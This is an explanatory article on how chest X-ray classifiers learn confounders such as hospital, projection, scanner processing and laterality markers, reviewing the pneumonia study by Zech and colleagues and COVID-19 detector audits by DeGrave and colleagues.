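# Hospital markers, scanner signatures and other confounders learned by medical imaging models

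## What a chest X-ray shows besides disease

Doctors order chest X-rays to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and other conditions. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to find the same conditions, mostly on a handful of public image collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes four of the largest, each from a single institution: MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 images from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, with 224,316 from Stanford; PadChest, with 160,868 from a hospital in Spain; and ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

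Neural networks that read chest X-rays can perform nearly as well as radiologists on new images from the collection they were trained on. But some have learned to recognise the hospital, the X-ray machine or the lettering on the film, and their diagnoses partly depended on it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this early on with images from three American hospital systems. The hospital is a confounder here, meaning something other than the disease that is associated with the diagnosis in the data and leaves a trace in the image. A chest X-ray picks up many such traces between the doctor's order and the file on which a network trains.

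### From the order to the training file

A patient who can walk stands with the chest against a detector in the radiology department, and the beam passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA). For a patient too ill to leave the bed, a technician brings a mobile machine to the ward and takes a portable X-ray, usually from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP). Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* notes that portable X-rays go to the sickest patients, so the choice of machine is evidence about the diagnosis.

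Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, measured the association between projection and disease labels in ChestX-ray14, where 40% of the images are AP (front-to-back). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of an image being labeled "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, a typical sign of pneumonia) were 3.27 times as high for AP as for PA (back-to-front) images. For an enlarged heart, the ratio was only 1.19. These differences probably arise both because sicker patients are more often imaged AP and because the projection changes how the chest looks. Yayan had no record of how ill the patients were, so could not separate the two effects.

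In an anteroposterior (AP) image, the heart lies farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow than in a posteroanterior (PA) one, and the shoulder blades overlap the upper lungs, as *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains. In intensive care, the X-ray tube is often 40 inches from the detector instead of the ideal 72, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, and a patient in pain may not manage a full breath. Sometimes the patient's chin hangs into the top of the frame, mostly in AP views; *The hanging chin sign as a mortality predictor in geriatric patients* treats this as a clinical sign. A network could use these features to recognise many bedside images, even if they carried no text markers.

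The machine's manufacturer can change along with the projection. In *Serum LDH*, a study of children with COVID-19, AP images came from a Shimadzu mobile unit at 100 cm and PA images from a Philips system at 180 cm. Because projection, distance and manufacturer vary together there, a network that detects any one of them can infer the other two.

Chest X-rays also usually show a laterality marker, an "L" or "R" that indicates the patient's side. The technician either places a metal letter in the beam or adds a digital one afterwards. Barry, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, checked 400 images at an Australian children's hospital and found a metal marker on 22% and a digital one on 72%. Of the 22 images with no marker, 12 came from mobile examinations. Some of those 12 may originally have had a digital marker, because the hospital's viewing software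 cropped images from mobile examinations and removed any digital letter outside the field of view. A follow-up at the same hospital by Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020), also titled *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, found a marker on 99% of images. However, 23.5% of the images taken inside the department had a correct metal marker, while none of the 56 portable images did. The type of marker can therefore be associated with whether an image was taken at the bedside, even when nearly every image has a marker.

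Before anyone reads an X-ray, the manufacturer's software compresses the detector's raw values into a range the eye can use, sharpens edges and suppresses noise. In mammography, according to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, each manufacturer has proprietary software, several versions are in use at once, and settings change over the years, so old images look different from new ones. *Contemporary research in digital radiography* reports that X-ray departments rarely change the manufacturer's defaults, which helps keep the look of each manufacturer's images consistent. When departments do change them, even machines of the same model can produce images that look different. The two GE machines in *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* were the same model in the same Cambridge hospital trust, but the radiologists had chosen different processing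 for each. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) points out that mobile machines also give noisier images because their generators have less power.

The hospital archive keeps the result as a DICOM file, which holds the pixels and a header. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) lists its images' header fields, which include the patient's age and sex, the spacing and bit depth of the pixels, and the "window", the range of raw values to display between black and white. A network normally receives only the pixels, but these can include text. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, explain that the X-ray machine writes annotations over the image before the archive receives it, so nobody can recover the original. They blacked out names and dates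 and kept useful text such as the orientation. Their reviewers still found words like "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). Zech and colleagues discovered only after their experiments that the archive at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York held the emergency department's Fujifilm images with black and white reversed.

The publisher of a dataset then converts the image files. Johnson and colleagues rescaled each image to 256 grey levels, applied histogram equalization (which spreads the pixels so that every grey level is about equally common) and saved it as a JPEG at quality 95. *ChestX-ray8* (2017), which describes the first version of the NIH collection, reports that images were reduced from about 3000 × 2000 pixels to 1024 × 1024, with grey levels set by the display window in each file's header. The same X-ray processed by both teams would therefore produce two different files. *Debiasing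 pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022) shows two other chest X-ray collections that a person can tell apart by brightness and contrast alone until equalization removes the difference.

Last, the researcher shrinks the image, commonly to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for networks pretrained on photographs. A 3000 × 2000 original is left with about one pixel for every 120 it had. Faint findings can disappear at this size, and Zech and colleagues suspected that losing them pushes networks towards confounders. The laterality marker remains visible, and their network detected it at this size.

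In the big public datasets, software extracted each diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", although the software had labelled the image as pneumonia. Datasets also have different rules for labelling doubtful wording. So when the share of images labelled with a diagnosis (its prevalence) differs between two sources, part of the difference may come from the labelling rather than the patients.

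### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

A classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes the pixels and returns a probability $p$ that the patient has, say, pneumonia. Training compares $p$ with the label $y$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) through a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the label is pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, whether or not the model based that output on the lungs. The training algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

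Suppose that hospitals A and B each supply half of the images, and that 40% of the images from A but only 2% of those from B show pneumonia. A network that has learned only the overall pneumonia rate outputs 0.21 for every image, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.51 per image. If it also learns to tell the hospitals apart, but learns nothing about disease, it can output 0.40 for A and 0.02 for B, which lowers the loss to 0.39. Training will produce this improvement if the hospital is easy to identify from the pixels.

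Researchers usually report performance as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. For example, if five patients have scores of 0.9 (pneumonia), 0.7 (healthy), 0.6 (pneumonia), 0.3 (healthy) and 0.2 (healthy), there are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. If ties count as half, the network that can only tell A from B has an AUC of 0.79.

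That network's measured performance depends on where the test images come from. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from their two larger hospital systems into training, 10% into a set for tuning choices such as when to stop training, and 20% into a test set. Testing on these held-out patients is an internal test, because they are new patients from the same sources the network trained on. An external test uses images from other sources. At another hospital, C, being able to tell A from B doesn't help, so the 0.79 should fall towards 0.5. The generalization gap is the difference between internal and external performance.

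A gap between internal and external performance does not prove that the network relied on a confounder, though. Shin and colleagues trained a model on images from a single X-ray system in Vietnam, so it could not have learned to associate the type of machine with the diagnosis. Its AUC still fell from 0.966 in internal tests to 0.658 on images from one Indonesian system. Applying histogram equalization to both the training and test images raised the external AUC to 0.917, which suggests that unfamiliar grey levels caused most of the drop. A model can also rely on a confounder without showing a gap. Sicker patients get portable X-rays at nearly every hospital, so a network that raises its estimate at any sign of a portable machine may do well in external tests, as Zech noted in his post. Such a network would be of little use to a doctor who already knows that the patient was X-rayed in bed.

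### Shortcuts, and three claims about them

The current use of the word "shortcut" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a simple network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops to guessing when the arrangement changes. It had learned to sort by position, since nothing in the training data favoured shape instead. In medical imaging, a shortcut is a trained model's decision rule that uses a confounder. The confounder is a property of the data, and a model trained on that data does not necessarily learn to use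 it.

Confounding is complete when all positive images come from one source and all negative images from another, as in some merged COVID-19 datasets. Dack and Dai (2025) remark in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* that such a split would make the learning task trivial. A classifier that uses only the source then scores an AUC of 1 on the internal test, and no internal test, however large, can distinguish it from one that uses the appearance of the lungs.

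Three claims here are easily confused but need different evidence. The first is that a cue is detectable, meaning that a network can read it from the image when trained to do so. Dack and Dai tested this by taking 100,000 images from each of the four public collections, cropping them to the lungs, covering the upper corners and saving them all with the same compression. They then trained three networks of different design to name the collection. The average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 98, 99 and 95 out of 100. When only the heart and lung region remained, the best network still scored 99. None of these steps undoes any processing the publishers applied before release, which may explain much of the result. These networks were trained to find the source, so the results do not show how a network trained to find pneumonia would behave.

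The claim that a disease model encodes the cue is stronger. It means that the hospital can be identified from the model's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image just before the final prediction. Researchers can check this by freezing the model and training a small classifier to predict the hospital from the embedding. A model may encode the hospital without using it, since the final step can give those numbers no weight.

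A cue matters for patients if the diagnosis depends on it. One way to test this is to change the cue without changing the disease, for instance by painting out the marker, and see whether the prediction changes. Another is to retrain the model on data in which the cue and the disease are no longer correlated. Saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the output, are somewhat weaker evidence. Zech's post shows one for an X-ray that the network placed at the 97.5th percentile of pneumonia risk. The strongest contributions came from the lower edge of the frame, while parts of the suspicious area in the right lung counted against pneumonia. This suggests that the network relied on the wrong features, but the map has only 7 × 7 cells, each of which draws on a wider area than it covers, and Zech could only guess what the edge represented, perhaps the scanner or the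 protocol.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most early chest X-ray models were convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides the same small filters across the whole image and records how strongly each one matches at every position. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, so edges combine into textures and textures into larger structures. Many CNNs average over all positions at the end. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The ViT turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called attention then combines information from all the patches.

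There were decent reasons to hope that the choice of architecture would matter. Geirhos and colleagues list it with the training data, the loss and the optimisation method as things that determine which rules a network learns readily. They add that a CNN's design would have prevented it from taking the shortcut in the star-and-moon task. Zech and colleagues called architectures made for radiology an important step, since networks designed for photographs have no built-in information that pneumonia is in the lungs. A ViT can relate distant parts of the chest to each other from its first layer, which might in theory favour anatomy over the local textures on which standard image networks tend to rely. However, the star-and-moon result has limited relevance to chest X-rays, because the shortcut in that task was position, which convolution makes hard to use. A metal "L" has the same shape in every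 corner of the film, so a filter that matches it in one corner matches it in all of them.

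## Pneumonia models tested across three hospital systems

In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested whether networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital also worked at another. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for any X-ray network. The team used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from 30,805 patients in the NIH collection, 42,396 from 12,904 patients at Mount Sinai, and 3,807 from 3,683 patients in Indiana University's hospital network.

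The patients differed a lot between the three hospital systems. According to the labels, the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. The NIH collection doesn't record whether patients were inpatients or outpatients, but Zech and colleagues thought it probably included many outpatients because its pneumonia rate was close to Indiana's. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, at 63 on average, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana.

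The network was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional design with about seven million weights. Rajpurkar and colleagues had used the same design in 2017 for CheXNet, a pneumonia detector they described as performing at the level of radiologists. Zech and colleagues wanted results they could compare with CheXNet. They started from weights learned on photographs and trained the network to predict nine findings at once, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They expected the extra findings to improve training, but evaluated only the pneumonia output. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They didn't train any pneumonia model on Indiana images, so all of those images could serve as an external test.

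### Performance inside and outside the training hospitals

Zech and colleagues reported these AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the table's five comparisons between a model's internal test and a test at another hospital system, the external result was significantly lower. The NIH model fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH, and the pooled model, trained on both, fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two single-hospital models also did slightly worse in Indiana than on their internal tests, but those differences could be due to chance.

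The predicted probabilities transferred much worse than the AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients. For a well-calibrated model, a plot of the observed rate of pneumonia against the predicted probability has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images, so its estimates there were far too high, and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images.

The pooled model scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of that set and 0.733 on the NIH part. Models trained on data from each hospital alone scored about the same, at 0.802 and 0.750 respectively. Pooling the data therefore did almost nothing to improve how well the model ranked patients within either hospital.

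To imitate a screening programme, the team set a threshold for each test set at which the model flagged about 95% of the pneumonia cases. On the mixed set, the pooled model then correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia. The figure was 45% on the Mount Sinai images alone, 23% on the NIH images alone and 23% on the Indiana images. A doctor usually reads X-rays from one hospital, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

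### How far the hospital alone gets a model

After outside reviewers saw the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model for comparison. It scores each X-ray with its hospital's average pneumonia rate in the training data, without using the image, so all Mount Sinai patients rank above all NIH patients. Its AUC is easy to calculate by hand.

The test set contained 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the overall prevalences, that means about 2,869 positive and 5,519 negative images from Mount Sinai, and 265 positive and 21,797 negative images from the NIH. Altogether there are 3,134 positives and 27,316 negatives, which can form about 85.6 million pairs of one positive and one negative image. The trivial model ranks a pair correctly if the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH. If both are from the same hospital, the scores tie and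 the pair counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{2869 \times 21797 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2869 \times 5519 + 265 \times 21797)}{3134 \times 27316} \approx 0.857$$

The model gets 73% of the pairs right, ties on 25% and gets just under 2% wrong. Counting each tie as half right, this gives an AUC slightly below the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues report. The difference arises because the test images didn't exactly match the whole collection. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity reported for Mount Sinai imply that nearly 36% of its test images were positive, compared with 34.2% of all its images.

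Ranking images by hospital alone, with no information from the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 on this test, well above the 0.750 that the NIH network achieved on its own hospital's patients. The same pair-counting explains the pooled model's 0.931. In about a quarter of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the model's AUC on those pairs is known (0.805 for one hospital and 0.733 for the other). To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, which is about the same share that ranking by hospital alone gets right. The pooled model thus performed like a single-hospital model that also adds a fixed amount to the score of every Mount Sinai image.

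This doesn't quite prove that the pooled model used the hospital, since a perfect pneumonia detector would also rank every cross-hospital pair correctly. Perhaps pneumonia in a bedridden Mount Sinai patient is easy to distinguish from the lungs of an NIH outpatient. The table offers some support for this. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned how the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, but its 0.862 on the mixed set implies that it ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. The figure for the NIH model is about 79%. Some of the pooled model's 98% may therefore come from detecting pneumonia rather than recognizing the hospital.

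### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues next changed the association between hospital and disease while keeping everything else as constant as they could. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, the overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5% and was the same for men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a new network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images.

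The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), tabulates the results. The "hospital alone" column below comes from the same pair-counting as before.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
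| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the network did about equally well on internal images (AUC 0.739) and external images from Indiana (0.732). As the difference in prevalence grew, performance rose on the internal images and fell on the Indiana images. In the cohort with nearly all its cases at Mount Sinai, the AUC was 0.899 internally and only 0.641 externally.

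The pooled model's internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.849 when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from the NIH. It should not have risen if the model's success had come only from Mount Sinai's sicker patients. This is the study's best evidence that the diagnosis depended on the hospital. The obvious explanation is that the network recognised the hospital and gave higher pneumonia estimates to images from whichever one had more pneumonia in training.

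The evidence that this made the models worse in Indiana is somewhat weaker. The paper's significance tests compare each network's internal and external results, not the Indiana results of different networks. The 95% confidence intervals in Indiana overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one trained on the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort. All four skewed networks scored below the balanced one, as expected if the shortcut did harm. But changing how many cases come from each hospital also changes what the network can learn about pneumonia itself. In the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort, 990 of the 1,000 cases come from one hospital, with its own patients and labelling rule, which could also lower performance elsewhere.

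In the main experiment by Zech and colleagues, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the single-hospital models, so the results do not show that pooling was harmful. The pooled model had trained on far more images, and they came from two hospitals instead of one. But the confounder clearly made its internal AUC of 0.931 a very misleading estimate of how it would perform elsewhere.

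In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues examined this trade-off on a larger scale, using the same network design and four public chest X-ray collections. They trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both on images from the two sources. For each network, they recorded worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the added images came from one of the hospitals in the test. When they kept the number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

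In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify. That pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used information about which hospital an image came from. Extra data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart, but it seldom improved detection of pneumonia and often made it considerably worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to detect, so the network relies less on the hospital.

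### Recognising the hospital and the ward

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). For Indiana, which had far fewer training images, it was right on 737 of 771 (95.6%).

The team then looked at where in the image this information was. The network's last convolutional layer divides the X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid, and the team calculated the network's prediction from each region alone. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% probability. The count ranged from 21 to 49 per image. The corners contributed most, and in individual images the laterality marker stood out.

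Covering the marker would therefore probably not have stopped the model from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues suspected that it was also using subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. The count of 35.7 slightly overstates the evidence for this, because a nearby marker may still affect the result for a region over the lung. But Dack and Dai later supported the same conclusion by showing that the source of the images could be recognized almost perfectly with everything outside the heart and lungs blacked out.

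Such differences also exist within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's records identified the department for 31,076 portable X-rays, 28,841 from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. A network trained to tell the two groups apart correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency department images in the test set. Zech and colleagues noticed the visible differences between the groups only when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored inverted. The Fujifilm images also carried distinctive printed text that gave the patient's side and identified the X-ray as portable.

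This finding suggests that a hospital may not avoid confounding by building a model solely from its own data. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1%) than in the emergency ones (32.8%), so a pneumonia network there could improve its predictions by recognising the machine that took each image.

The network would have gained little from knowing the department, though, because there were so few emergency images that ranking these portable X-rays by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. Portability was probably a more useful cue. If the two percentages hold for all 31,076 images, only about 17% of Mount Sinai's other images were positive, and most of those were not portable X-rays. Ranking images by whether they belonged to the portable group would give an AUC of about 0.60. A network may therefore detect a cue perfectly but gain almost nothing from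 it in predicting the disease, because the gain depends on the prevalences.

### A common retelling

The study has become a standard example of shortcut learning, and some of its details have changed in later accounts. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the pneumonia model learned to identify hospitals almost perfectly, for example from a metal marker, and could then predict fairly well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, cite Geirhos and colleagues for a model that relied on watermarks showing the hospital instead of the lungs.

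The near-perfect accuracy and the heatmaps with bright laterality markers came from the network trained to identify the hospital, a task for which the markers were directly useful. The resampling experiment shows that the pneumonia networks used information about the hospital, but not which image features it came from. Zech and colleagues never removed a marker from an image to see whether the predicted risk of pneumonia changed. They wrote only that models "can leverage" such features when these correlate with the disease.

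The pooled model also learned more about pneumonia than is sometimes claimed. Patients at a single hospital all have the same hospital cue, so that cue alone would give an AUC of 0.5. The model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Other confounders, such as the use of portable scanners, could explain part of the margin above 0.5, but probably not all of it.

The hospital's announcement overstated the findings in another way. Mount Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems* (2018) reported that the networks "cheated at their predictive task" by using the prevalence of pneumonia at the training institution. This is a fair summary for networks trained on two hospitals with different prevalences. It cannot explain why the two single-hospital models did worse at each other's hospitals, because a network trained at one hospital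 cannot learn differences in prevalence between hospitals.

Some direct evidence shows that a disease model used markers and printed text, but it is anecdotal. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* presents heatmaps from a network that Zech trained to detect disease in NIH images. The network ranked one X-ray at the 88th percentile of pneumonia risk. The suspicious area in the upper right lung counted strongly against pneumonia, while the word "PORTABLE", the laterality marker and the edges of the frame counted in favour. In images of enlarged hearts, the heart contributed strongly, but the marker also had an influence. On one X-ray from a non-portable machine, the area around the marker lowered the estimate.

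Zech chose these images as illustrations, and he could not test the idea systematically because the NIH collection doesn't record which X-rays were portable. The journal article says only that a pneumonia network "could potentially learn" to assign a higher risk to portable X-rays. Zech and his colleagues raised the same concern about chest drains and collapsed lungs.

### Few cases in Indiana and different labels

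The external test in Indiana included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Moving one case from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/39, or about 0.026. The NIH model's drop in Indiana, from 0.750 to 0.725, was about that size. The abstract calls the performance of the two single-hospital models in Indiana "equivalent", but the confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model there ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which is compatible with either a serious loss of performance or a small gain. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real declines for this reason.

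Labelling is a more awkward problem, because each source used a different method. Human curators labelled the Indiana images from the radiologists' reports, and the NIH used software with handwritten rules. Mount Sinai's images had no labels at first, so the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a text classifier to label the rest. Zech and colleagues show in the preprint that, in a trial on 122 of those reports, the classifier found 34 of the 41 positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. The classifier also followed a looser rule than the other two sources, counting an image as positive if a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

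The 34.2% at Mount Sinai therefore reflects both sicker patients and more generous labelling, and how much each contributed is unknown. A network gains just as much from recognising the hospital either way, because the training loss depends only on the labels. The distinction does matter for the external tests, because the NIH model faced a different definition of pneumonia at Mount Sinai as well as different patients and machines. Part of its drop to 0.695 there could have occurred even if the network had looked only at the lungs.

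The team also did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and designed the tests of hospital and department recognition after training the pneumonia models. This warrants some caution about borderline results, such as the smaller differences between hospitals. It hardly affects the resampling results, where the internal AUC rose by 0.16 in the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort, or the hospital recognition result, where the model misidentified two of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

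## COVID-19 detectors tested on X-rays from new sources

Each hospital in the study by Zech and colleagues had patients with and without pneumonia, so recognising the hospital only changed the probability of pneumonia. Researchers who built COVID-19 detectors in 2020 had worse data. Few X-rays of the new disease were public, and many teams took their negative images from archives that predated the pandemic, so an image's source could reveal its label. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues, 2021) found that the public datasets for this task mainly combined sources in this way, and warned that published results might be too optimistic. Reported accuracies were often well over 90%, according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and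 Verhaegen, 2022).

### How researchers assembled the datasets

GitHub-COVID was a popular source of positive images, which Cohen, Morrison and Dao gathered from websites and from figures in scientific papers. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues had used such images in earlier work, and listed their problems in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Many came from PDF files, in colour and at reduced size, after unknown processing. The stage of the disease was unknown, and sometimes the exact source was too.

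*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of COVID-19 imaging models, adds that anyone could upload images to many public repositories, and that nobody guaranteed the patients had COVID-19. Journals also probably publish the more severe or unusual cases, so a collection built from their figures doesn't represent the patients a hospital sees.

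For images without COVID-19, some teams used the NIH collection. Others used a pneumonia dataset from Kermany and colleagues, whose patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients in such studies were over 40 on average, according to Ben Ahmed and colleagues. A small child's rib cage looks quite different from an adult's, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. Of the 61 studies that Roberts and colleagues examined in detail, 16 used these children as controls, often without mentioning their age. At most 26 of the 61 used X-rays and the rest used CT scans, so the 16 were probably a majority of the X-ray studies.

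Other people then merged the collections again and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. In one of the reviewed studies, the supposedly external test set included both collections used to train the model. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, analysed 19 COVID-19 X-ray datasets and also criticised careless mixing of sources.

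In many of these datasets, each source supplies only one class, so source and class are completely confounded. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as compression, lettering or patient age, then separates the classes perfectly. Signs of disease in the lungs cannot separate them perfectly, because some patients with a positive laboratory test have X-rays that look normal.

The training loss also does little to push the network to learn about the lungs. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, a network that recognised the hospital could still lower its loss further by detecting pneumonia. With complete confounding, a network that recognises the source can bring its loss close to 0 by outputting nearly 1 for one source and nearly 0 for the other. It may still learn some signs of disease, since these also lower the loss early in training.

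### Two merged datasets, each tested on the other

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested how COVID-19 detectors perform on X-rays from new hospitals. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that other teams had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the trained models themselves. He and his colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from a typical design and varying the details, and audited hundreds of networks. Their results apply to models built from the published instructions rather than to any one published model.

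Their main network was a DenseNet-121, the design Zech and colleagues had used. They trained it on two datasets. Dataset I follows the usual recipe of 2020, with GitHub-COVID for the positives and ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection, for the negatives. Dataset II was a seemingly better case. Its positives came from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection from the regional hospital system in Valencia, Spain, and its negatives from PadChest, which comes from a single hospital in the same region. The same research team had published both. The preprint gives the size of each archive and its share of AP (front-to-back) images:

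| Archive | Role | Images | AP images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-COVID | Dataset I, positives | 408 | 26% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Dataset I, negatives | 112,120 | 40% |
| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Dataset II, positives | 1,596 | 58.1% |
| PadChest | Dataset II, negatives | 96,270 | 4.7% |

Confounding in Dataset I was apparently not quite complete, because only 76.5% of the GitHub-COVID images were positive. But even if the other 96 or so images counted as negatives, ranking images by source alone would still give an AUC of 0.9996.

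Each dataset served as the external test for networks trained on the other. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report mean AUCs of 0.992 internally and 0.76 externally for one training set, and 0.995 and 0.70 for the other. The first pair fits Dataset I, for which they say the model lost half of its predictive performance. An AUC of 0.76 keeps 53% of the advantage over chance (0.5) that 0.992 had. The University of Washington's Allen School, where the team worked, announced that the models' accuracy had fallen by half. This is misleading, since half the original AUC would be no better than guessing.

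DeGrave and colleagues expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because both of its archives came from one region. However, all the positives still came from one archive and all the negatives from the other. PadChest covers one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ several, and the two archives date from different periods. They also differ greatly in projection. Ranking images by projection alone, with every AP image above every PA (back-to-front) image, would give an AUC of 0.77 on Dataset II.

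Whether each source supplies both positive and negative images matters more than how similar the sources are. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the gap almost disappeared when two very different hospital systems had the same prevalence of pneumonia. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should collect both positive and negative images.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether differences between the datasets' positive cases could explain the gap. The images in GitHub-COVID came mostly from publications, so they were likely to show visible disease. The labels in BIMCV-COVID-19+ came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive while the lungs look clear on an X-ray. Even a network that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 would miss such patients and score worse. The team relabelled the BIMCV-COVID-19+ images, counting one as positive only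 if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The gap persisted, as it did in simpler networks and in networks that predicted only COVID-19 instead of 15 findings at once.

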